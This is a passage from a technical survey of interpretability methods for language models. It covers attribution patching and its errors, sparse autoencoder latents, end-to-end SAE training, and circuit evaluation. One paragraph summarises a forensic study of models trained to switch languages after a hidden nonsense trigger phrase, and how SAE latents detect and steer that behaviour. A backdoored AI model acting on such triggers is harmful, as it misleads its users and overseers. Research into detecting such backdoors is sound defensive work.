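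Log-probabilities also saturate. Zeroing the verb latent would lower the log-probability of "is" by 1.07, but the gradient estimate is 0.60, because the log-probability becomes more sensitive to the logit as the token becomes less likely. The estimates for the logit difference are exact, because both latents act linearly on the logits in this example. In a real model, latents also act through later layers, so the relation is only approximately linear. Probabilities are even less linear. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Accuracy doesn't work as a target, because a small change almost never alters which token is most likely, so its gradient is nearly always zero.

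When different targets disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. But it can rise because the wrong answer became less likely, even if the right one didn't become more likely, so they also recommend checking the two tokens separately. Some tasks have too many right answers for a comparison of two tokens. In one of Elimadi's tasks, the model completes a range of years, and any end year after the start year is correct. The target there is the total probability of the correct years minus that of the incorrect ones.

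Researchers can use the loss on any text because it doesn't require choosing a pair of tokens, but the sign of the estimated effect depends on which token comes next. In the table, zeroing the verb latent raises the loss if the next token is "is" and lowers it if the next token is "near". If "is" followed 70 per cent of the time and "near" 30 per cent, the average estimate would be 0.7 · 0.60 − 0.3 · 1.40 = 0, even though the latent strongly affects the prediction every time. Averaging the absolute values of the estimates gives 0.84 instead. This average measures how much the latent affects the loss, but not whether it improves the predictions.

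## When do gradient estimates agree with real interventions?

Gradient estimates agreed poorly with real patches in an early comparison by Syed and colleagues. They tested attribution patching on edges, the connections through which one attention head or MLP feeds a later one, in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531.

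Syed and colleagues interpreted the slope to mean that the method overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But scatter alone could produce this slope. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1. The estimates were about as spread out as the true effects, but often wrong about individual edges. The most extreme estimates did have a real bias. When the researchers moved such an edge's value gradually from one input's to the other's, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start overestimated the full effect.

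Despite this, ranking edges by their estimates and keeping the top ones recovered circuits that people had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, it did so better than ACDC, a search that makes real patches. This works because a ranking only has to put the important edges above the rest. In one task, indirect object identification, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Only six edges outside the known circuit for this task had estimates beyond ±0.25. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, so recovering them is a noisy measure of success.

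### Effects that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues (2024) studied why attribution patching can give important components a score near zero. One reason is saturated attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could move the attention elsewhere. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them.

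The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the target by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.7 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the reduction as 1.0, the estimated total effect is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass with different parts of the gradient blocked, so that contributions that cancel in one pass don't cancel in all of them.

Zhang and Wang implemented AtP* themselves because they found no official implementation, and tested it on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. It reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, but the error on MLP neurons only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent. Their own correction reduced these errors to 1.0 and 11.7 per cent.

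### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's correction adds back the second-order term that attribution patching leaves out. For a patch that changes an activation by δ,

true effect = gradient estimate + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the target's curvature. A researcher can calculate the middle term without ever writing out H, by running backpropagation a second time on the product of the gradient and δ.

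Most of the error from this curvature must come from the layers after the patched component, even though every MLP neuron has a curved activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the neuron's own curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04) and was 2 to 66 times smaller. Using it to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction. For SAE latents, the curvature comes from later layers by construction, because a latent's value enters the activation linearly.

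Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ · δᵀHδ| / |gradient estimate|

In the earlier example with m(a) = a² and a = 2, the correction is 4 and the estimate is −8, so the score R is 0.5. When R is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with R above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had such large errors. The score separated good estimates from bad ones far better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

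One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated names in the indirect-object task and has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which moved the head up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

In four models, the correction reduced the median error across attention heads from 4–7 per cent to about 1 per cent. The results are more mixed for the five heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error on these heads as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version recalculates both terms at five points along the patch.

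| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

On Pythia-410M the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. No method did well on the factual task. Curvature can't fully explain the remaining errors, because integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of samples grows, yet on Pythia-410M the error was slightly higher with 35 samples (18.5 per cent) than with ten.

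The one-step correction takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. Correcting only the flagged components takes less time, but the threshold determines how much of the benefit remains. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97 per cent of the improvement and took 28 per cent as long. A threshold of 0.3 flagged between 7 and 19 per cent of the components in three models and reduced their median error by only 10 to 30 per cent.

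### Why single latents are easier

Zhang and Wang also tested about 2,500 SAE latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the same indirect-object task. The ordinary gradient estimates had a correlation with the true effects of 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The correction still removed more than 80 per cent of the small remaining error.

The difference from the early result on edges probably comes largely from the size of the patch. Making a patch ten times smaller shrinks the gradient estimate tenfold and the second-order term a hundredfold, so the relative error falls tenfold. A single latent is usually a small part of the activation. When Zhang and Wang replaced GPT-2's entire residual-stream activation at a position, attribution patching had a median error of 42 per cent.

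Even with a correlation of 0.9996, some estimates could be poor. The latents with the largest effects mostly determine the correlation, so a latent with a small effect could have a large relative error without lowering it much. The result also comes from one model and one task.

### Activation statistics can't replace the gradient

Many researchers choose latents without using gradients or interventions. They look for latents that are more active on texts with some property, then steer or ablate them to try to change the model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether these activation statistics can determine what an intervention will do.

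In general, a model's activations and outputs on natural inputs don't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every natural input, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). If one model outputs the first coordinate and another outputs the second, they behave identically on these inputs, so any statistic computed from their activations and outputs is the same for both. But raising only the first coordinate by 1 raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second model's output unchanged.

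Guo and colleagues prove a general version for interventions that move the activation, on average, in a direction that is not a linear combination of the differences between activations in the data. One can then add a linear term to the model's response that is constant on all the data but changes the intervention's effect by any amount, positive or negative. The data can't rule out such a term without further assumptions about the model. In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences between their activations spanned at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering direction lay outside that span. More varied prompts would span more dimensions, so the proof applies most clearly to small sets of similar prompts. A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

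To find out how much this matters, Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a linear probe, which is a regression that predicts the model's output from its activations. They measured how far the activation at the last token pointed along a latent's decoder direction, and regressed the log-probability of the right answer on that number. The slope of the regression implies what should happen if someone changes the activation along that direction. It can differ from the gradient's answer for any of three reasons:

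- The response is curved, so the slope between prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt.
- Other things vary along with the latent, and the regression gives the latent credit for them. This includes the latent's own activity at earlier tokens, which the probe does not read.
- In an ablation, the size of the change and the model's sensitivity may vary together. Suppose a latent has a value of 2 on half the prompts, where the gradient is 1, and a value of 0 on the rest, where the gradient is also 0. The average estimate for zeroing it is −1, but multiplying the average value by the average gradient gives −0.5.

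The experiments covered four models, with one residual-stream SAE in each, and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. Ten of the tasks had enough prompts for the main comparisons. For steering by a fixed amount, the table's second column gives the median size of the gradient's estimate as a share of the probe's. The last two columns give the share of ablations for which each method got the direction of the effect right.

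| Model | Gradient estimate as share of probe's | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe scores worse than guessing partly because of the scoring rule. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for any latent that is never active there. In three of the models, 29 to 37 per cent of all ablations of latents picked by one activation-based method were cases where the probe predicted almost no effect but the gradient predicted an effect. In Llama the share was 4 per cent.

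The gradients also matched the effects of very small steering changes almost exactly. This is mainly a check on the software, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change. The sign remained correct for nearly all latents even when the change was as large as the latent's highest observed value, which is a more informative result. At five times that size, most effects differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate. A single gradient is therefore not a reliable guide when researchers steer well above a latent's natural range, as they often do.

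Gradients were also better for choosing latents. In 28 cases, Guo and colleagues could check which of several candidate latents had the largest steering effect. Choosing by gradient identified the right latent in 16 of them, compared with 3 for the activation-based method that had supplied the candidates and 1 for the size of the probe's slope. They chose this comparison after seeing their overall results, so it is weaker evidence than the sign test, which they had specified in advance.

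For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Gradient estimates from one backward pass were close to both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards because it shows the contrast clearly, so it is not a typical case.

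*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using only interventions. It studied language models trained to switch from English to French or German after a certain nonsense phrase. SAE latents could detect the phrase almost perfectly. At layer 15 of the larger model, the best latents for French and German each had an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Yet steering could make the model switch to French on up to 95 per cent of ordinary prompts, and to German on only 7 per cent. The best detection and steering scores may come from different SAEs, and German may be harder to induce because the models had seen little of it in training. Still, latents that detect the phrase equally well need not give equal control over the model's output.

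### Attributing a classifier instead of the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report results that seem to contradict the good results for gradients. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the latents of an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They estimated which latents mattered with integrated gradients, a single gradient, and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. They then changed each latent in GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

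The attributions and the measured effects were only weakly related. Across 116 latents, the size of the SHAP score had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and the signs did not match at all. Most of the associations were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests, because some will look significant by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four of eight tests with a linear classifier as still significant, but SHAP and the two gradient methods are mathematically identical for a linear classifier, so only two of four distinct tests remained significant. With a small neural network as the classifier, two of seven did.

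These attributions explain the classifier, which can use any latent that tends to be active in positive reviews, whether or not GPT-2's later layers use it to choose the next word. The interventions test whether GPT-2 uses the latent. Guo and colleagues computed gradients through the language model, using the same output they measured in the interventions. Their regression probes, which are more like the classifiers in the SHAP study, also did badly. The two studies are therefore consistent, and neither gives a reason to distrust gradients that run through the model.

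Other differences made the SHAP test harder to pass. Neither "wonderful" nor "awful" is a particularly natural way for GPT-2 to continue a finished review. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed or added words that plainly carried sentiment, the logit difference moved in the right direction in only 77 and 70 per cent of cases, so even perfect attributions could not have matched the logit difference closely. They also left out the SAE's error term when they measured interventions on its reconstruction, whereas Guo and colleagues kept it.

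For the linear classifier, the signs did not match because the sign of a latent's average SHAP score is largely a matter of chance. Averaged over many sentences, the score is the latent's weight in the classifier times the difference between its average value in those sentences and its average in a background sample. Both samples came from the same collection, so this difference is close to zero and could be positive or negative. If a latent with a weight of 0.5 averages 1.02 in the scored sentences and 1.05 in the background sample, its score is −0.015, although the classifier treats it as evidence of a positive review. The weights themselves had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.

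The attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the interventions. Correlations between methods were 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network classifier, so agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them describes the model correctly. Including latents that are inactive in a sentence can also make attribution look more accurate than it is, since ablating them can't change anything. SHAP scores for single sentences seemed to predict the size of effects much better than averaged scores did, but this advantage disappeared when Xie and Al-Moubayed left out the inactive latents. The single-sentence scores still predicted the direction of effects better.

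### When the target is another SAE's latents

The target in these experiments was a logit or a log-probability, which changes smoothly as activations change. Researchers who build attribution graphs also want to know how a latent affects latents in a later layer's SAE, which do not always change smoothly. In a TopK SAE, a latent just below the cutoff has a value of zero, and a tiny increase in its pre-activation can make that value jump to roughly the cutoff.

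Suppose k = 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 3.00, 1.00 and 0.98, so the first two are active. Zeroing a latent at an earlier layer lowers the second to 0.95 and leaves the others alone. The third latent now takes its place:

values before: 3.00, 1.00, 0

values after: 3.00, 0, 0.98

gradient estimate: 3.00, 0.95, 0

The gradient gives the right pre-activations, but the usual graph assumes that the same latents stay active, so it misses almost the whole change.

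*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared length of the change, on average. Reducing a latent by only a tenth changed the active set in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

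Li proposes a fix called the margin graph, which adds the estimated change to every latent's pre-activation, including those of inactive latents, and then picks the k largest again. This would be exact if the part of the model between the two SAEs were linear. For the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The other TopK pairs improved by similar or larger amounts. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the usual graph already had an error of only 0.075, because a ReLU latent's value rises gradually from zero. JumpReLU latents jump at their thresholds, but Li's experiments do not include them.

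Someone who only needs the new values can run the layer again. For 48 interventions at one position, this took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. The margin graph also lost its advantage when Li zeroed all 16 active latents of the Pythia-70M SAE together. Its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the usual graph, because the change was too large for the gradient to be accurate.

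More accurate latent values gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement by writing the predicted values into Pythia-70M at layer 4, keeping the old error term, and running the remaining layers. The target was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 with the margin graph and 0.146 with the usual graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

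The example with three latents shows how this can happen. If the directions of the second and third latents are perpendicular, swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction by a vector of length √(1.00² + 0.98²), or 1.40. The activation may have changed by only about 0.05. Since the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error term, the error term must then have changed by nearly 1.40 in the opposite direction. A researcher who writes in the new latent values but keeps the old error term passes the later layers a large change that never happened in the activation. The usual graph is wrong about the latents, but its change of 0.05 is much closer to the activation's actual change.

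The same thing happened in the real SAEs. In the TopK pairs, the latents that switched on or off changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the whole activation changed, and a change in the error term cancelled the excess. In the ReLU pair, the ratio was 0.045. So a latent that switches on after an intervention may reflect the SAE's cutoff more than the model. The output test covers one task and one small model, but the TopK rule causes the swaps, so similar ones should occur in other TopK SAEs with many latents near the cutoff.

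The problem gets worse if a researcher follows effects through several SAEs. When Li converted the estimated change into latents at a middle layer and back again before continuing, the error at the third layer was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. When Li skipped the middle SAE and carried the change through both layers as an ordinary activation, the error was 0.053.

### The estimates are accurate for any dictionary

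The gradient usually gives a good estimate of an intervention's effect when the target is smooth and the change stays within the latent's natural range. But the calculation doesn't require the latent to correspond to a feature of the model, and it works the same way for a direction picked at random. Guo and colleagues note that their formula for the gap between probes and gradients holds for any dictionary.

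In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, the reconstruction (2.6, 0.8) could be 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ or 2.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₃. With the gradient (0.5, −1) used earlier, the estimates for setting each latent to zero are

first version: −1 for latent 1, +0.5 for latent 2

second version: −1.3 for latent 1, +0.8 for latent 3

Both pairs add up to −0.5. If the later layers are linear, all four estimates are exact, and ablating the latents would confirm them. The two versions still differ in which directions are present and how much latent 1 contributes. Making the estimates more accurate can't resolve this difference, because they are already exact.

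## Does training an SAE on the model's outputs make it more faithful?

An ordinary SAE learns to reduce squared error, so it favours features that make a large difference to the activation, even if they hardly affect the predictions. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and other models. They found that a vector's length was a poor guide to its effect on the loss, which could vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on the vector's direction. Several groups have therefore used the model's outputs to train SAEs.

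### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error with the KL divergence. At every training step they splice in the reconstruction and compare the predictions with the original ones:

loss = KL between the two sets of predictions + λ‖z‖₁

The model's weights stay fixed, and nothing in this loss requires x̂ to resemble x. A second version, called end-to-end plus downstream, adds the squared difference between the spliced and original activations, averaged over all the later layers. This term excludes the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still drop whatever the later layers don't use.

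The table compares SAEs that increase GPT-2 small's loss by similar amounts. "Latents in use" counts the latents that activate at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column gives the average length of the reconstruction as a share of the activation's length, excluding the first token of each passage.

| Layer | Training | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase (nats) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
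| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 | 98% |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 | 67% |
| 2 | End-to-end plus downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 | 74% |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 92% |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 31% |
| 6 | End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 56% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 | 91% |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 | 15% |
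| 10 | End-to-end plus downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 | 32% |

SAEs trained with either kind of output training need about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs, or fewer, for the same increase in loss. At equal L0, they raise the loss less than 45 per cent as much. They take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the extra compute doesn't explain their advantage, because ordinary SAEs hardly improved when Braun and colleagues gave them twice the data or a larger dictionary.

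The three kinds of SAE also learn different directions. Latents lie closer together in an ordinary SAE. At layer 6, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.17 higher than in the end-to-end SAE and 0.04 higher than in the downstream version. This may mean that ordinary SAEs divide features more finely than the model's predictions require. For example, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "directed by", while latents in the downstream version responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Many end-to-end latents had no close counterpart in the ordinary SAE. The downstream latents fell into two groups, one close to ordinary latents and one very different from them.

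### Using gradients to choose the active latents

Olmo and colleagues kept squared error as the training loss but changed the rule that selects the active latents. Where TopK ranks latents by their pre-activations z, their gradient SAE ranks them by

score = z + β · z · |g · d|

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation and d is the latent's decoder direction. The product z · |g · d| is the size of the attribution-patching estimate for zeroing the latent. The k latents with the highest scores keep their original values, and the rest become zero.

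Suppose k = 1 and two latents have pre-activations of 1.0 and 0.8, with |g · d| equal to 0.1 and 0.9. TopK keeps the first. With β = 1, the scores are 1.10 and 1.52, so the gradient SAE keeps the second, whose activation stays at 0.8. Over many training steps, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations from directions that affect the loss. Because |g · d| was typically about 0.000025 in their experiments, Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, which makes the gradient term roughly 2.5 times as large as z.

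At this setting, the gradient SAEs' reconstruction error on GPT-2 small was comparable to that of TopK SAEs, and splicing them into the model raised its loss slightly less. Both measures got worse when β was too large. The gradient SAEs also had fewer latents that never activated (34 per cent compared with 43 per cent at an L0 of 32).

The largest difference appeared in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each latent's direction to unrelated activations and measured how much this raised the probability of the tokens that the direction points towards in the model's output layer. The average increase was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE's latents as for TopK latents. The most effective latents of both kinds were about equally strong, but fewer of the gradient SAE's latents had no effect. Human raters found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

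A drawback of this selection rule is that a gradient SAE's active latents depend partly on text the model has not yet processed, because the gradient of the loss depends on which token comes next. Two passages with the same opening produce the same activations until they diverge, but the SAE may describe those activations with different latents because the continuations differ. The active latents also can't be computed from the activations alone, since each use of the SAE requires a backward pass through the later layers.

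### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model forwards and backwards. Researchers also can't store activations from many texts, shuffle them, and use them to train several SAEs, as they usually do, because computing the KL divergence requires running whole passages in order.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and used the outputs only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical training run. The loss in this phase is

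½ · (squared error + α · KL), with α = squared error / KL

Karvonen recalculates α, the weight on the KL term, for every batch so that the squared error and the KL term contribute equally. If the squared error is 2 and the KL is 0.01, α is 200. The sum of the two terms is then halved, which keeps the total at 2, so the balance with any sparsity penalty doesn't change.

Fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 per cent of the loss increase caused by splicing the SAE into the model. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. At 160, an SAE trained only on squared error was already about as good as the end-to-end one. Training on outputs may therefore help TopK SAEs like these less than it helps the ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty that Braun and colleagues used.

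### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues keep the SAE fixed and fit the language model to it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million entries, while a rank-64 addition to it has only 256,000 trainable numbers. They train these numbers on the KL alone.

Inserting a single Gemma Scope SAE still raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.17 nats after the model's later layers were adapted on 15 million tokens. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues trained an SAE and then adapted the model, reaching a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours to reach the same loss. On Llama-3.2-1B, their method was 2 to 10 times faster, though end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss. Adaptation lowered the loss overall but raised it on 37 per cent of tokens.

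An explanation of the adapted model may not hold for the original. Deploying the adapted model could avoid this problem, but only someone who decides which model people use can do that. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 50.0 per cent without the SAE, compared with 49.3 per cent for the original, so the change did no obvious harm.

Fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the model seem to correct much the same error, because the loss barely improved further when Karvonen combined them. Chen and colleagues got 88 per cent of the benefit of adapting all the later layers by adapting only the one after the SAE. Karvonen also applied a rank-2 adapter to the SAE's own weights and got more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. A rank-2 change can move the decoder directions only within two dimensions, the same two for every latent, so it can't replace thousands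 of badly chosen directions with better ones. Much of the gain in loss therefore probably comes from a simple correction to the reconstructions, so it is only weak evidence that the latents themselves have improved.

### The right prediction by another path

An SAE trained on the model's outputs could also reconstruct an activation incorrectly and still lead to the right prediction. Suppose a later layer uses only the sum of two coordinates of the activation. The first represents "this text is in French" and the second "the last word was a French article", and either one makes French words more likely. If the activation is (3, 0), the reconstructions (3, 0) and (0, 3) lead to the same prediction and the same KL, so training on KL alone doesn't favor the correct one. Squared error would penalize (0, 3), which wrongly indicates that the last word was a French article.

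Braun and colleagues raised this concern themselves, and the lengths in their table show one way the problem can arise. A transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each component reads it. Shrinking the SAE's output can therefore lower the L1 penalty with little effect on what the next component reads. But each component then adds its output to the shrunken vector. If the activation is (3, 0) and the next component adds (0, 1), the sum is (3, 1). If the SAE outputs (0.3, 0) instead, the sum is (0.3, 1), which points in a very different direction. Later layers must then reach the same prediction from a different mixture of the two.

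### What the later layers show

Braun and colleagues measured how far the path changes by comparing activations in the layers after the SAE with those from a run without the SAE. The end-to-end SAEs produced much larger errors at every later layer than ordinary SAEs with the same loss increase. Rescaling the vectors to equal length before comparing them reduced the difference considerably, but the end-to-end SAEs still had the largest errors.

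An SAE's reconstruction can differ greatly from the original activations without much effect on the model's predictions. In layer 10, 593 latents of the ordinary SAE, but only two of the downstream version, formed a group pointing away from the activations' main direction of variance. The downstream version reproduced that direction well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) and poorly elsewhere (0.262). When Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with one from another text, at every position except the first, the KL was only 0.01. The ordinary SAE therefore used hundreds of latents to represent something that hardly affects the predictions, and omitting it was not a fault in the downstream version.

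Other evidence is harder to explain in this way. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different directions, although their predictions were equally good. Ordinary and downstream SAEs were much more consistent across seeds. Karvonen found that fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same loss as fine-tuning on KL and squared error together, but far worse reconstruction. Evidently, many different vectors lead to nearly the same outputs. Lee and Heimersheim found that the model responds differently to errors from end-to-end SAEs than to errors from ordinary ones, which also fits the idea that end-to-end SAEs use parts of the space that real activations seldom reach.

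Braun and colleagues answer the objection with the downstream version. Its errors in later layers were almost the same as an ordinary SAE's, and it needed only about half as many active latents. But an ordinary SAE also changes the later activations, so this result means only that the downstream version's path through the later layers is no more unusual than an ordinary SAE's. At layer 10, its reconstructions were still only a third as long as the original activations.

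Chen and colleagues checked their adapted models in a similar way and found that activations after the SAE moved slightly closer to the original model's. Their training had used only the final predictions, so this is independent evidence that lowering the KL needn't push later activations further from the original's. However, the SAE had already learned to approximate the activations and was fixed during that experiment, so it couldn't learn to exploit the later layers.

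### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to train for that directly. This is a good answer for behavioural faithfulness, because if the spliced model predicts well on new text, it does so regardless of how the SAE was trained.

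Training an SAE on KL makes a low KL weaker evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. A low KL from an SAE trained only on squared error suggests that it kept the information the model uses, since it wasn't trained to match the model's outputs. After training on KL, the low score could also mean that the SAE found different vectors that have the same effect on the outputs. Adding later layers' activations to the training loss rules out some of these vectors, but agreement at those layers is then no longer an independent check.

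In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on KL to replace all four MLPs of a small language model at once, then tested them on a kind of input they had not been trained on. Some transcoders read the original model's activations during training, while others read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. If each had learned to do what its MLP does, switching the inputs after training should make little difference. The best transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by 0.18 nats when tested on those activations, but transcoders from this group raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 nats after the switch. For transcoders trained on activations with errors, the increase was 0.32 nats at best before the switch and 1.6 to 2.2 nats after it.

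Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on faulty inputs had learned to compensate for each other's errors. Transcoders trained one at a time, also on KL, did less badly when all four ran together, with an increase of 0.56 to 0.99 nats, so joint training probably caused much of the problem. A single SAE can't fail in exactly this way, because it has no earlier replacements to compensate for, but it can still learn to exploit the later layers.

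Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, which divides the model's weights into parts instead of its activations, is also trained on KL but did not become fragile. Unlike training on KL alone, it requires the parts and a remainder to add up to the original weights, and the predictions must stay close to the original model's when many different combinations of parts are removed during training. The method's loss increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 nats whichever inputs it received. The best transcoders had a lower loss under matched conditions, so a researcher who compared only the quantity used in training would have chosen them, even though they failed after the switch.

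A different training target has a similar limit. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained so that simple linear classifiers or regressions can read the same information from the reconstruction as from the activation. The guarantee applies when researchers refit those classifiers or regressions to the reconstructions, but it doesn't extend to the model's own later layers, whose weights are fixed.

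## Can a set of latents account for a particular behaviour?

Loss and KL are averages over all kinds of text, so they can't be used to work out how a model does one particular thing, such as choosing between "is" and "are". For that, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. Early circuits for language models consisted of attention heads and MLPs, each of which does many unrelated things. Circuits made of latents should be easier to understand, and researchers can test such a circuit by running the model with everything else removed.

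### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". They used SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and built each circuit in four steps:

1. Treat every latent and every error term, at each token position, as a node.
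2. Use integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the target, the difference in log-probability between the two verb forms, and average it over many pairs of sentences.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect that passes through each connection, or edge, and keep the edges above a second threshold.

An edge's effect is the product of three numbers. Suppose an earlier latent falls by 2 when "athlete" becomes "athletes", a later latent rises by 0.5 for each unit of the earlier one, and the target rises by 0.4 for each unit of the later one. The edge between the two latents then has an effect of −2 · 0.5 · 0.4 = −0.4. The residual stream at one layer also affects the residual stream at the next through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Marks and colleagues subtract this indirect effect from the direct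 edge so that they don't count it twice.

Averaging a latent's effects across sentences before applying the threshold can remove nodes that matter. A latent that raises the target by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero, so it is left out of the circuit. In sentences built from a template, the same latent at two positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, where positions have no fixed role, Marks and colleagues add up a latent's effects over all positions.

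*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses sparse regression to look for dependencies between latents, because intervening on so many latents takes too much compute. These dependencies still need to be checked by intervention, since two latents can vary together without either affecting the other.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value at that position and measure the target, m(C). They compare this with the target in the whole model, m(M), and with everything ablated, m(∅):

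faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

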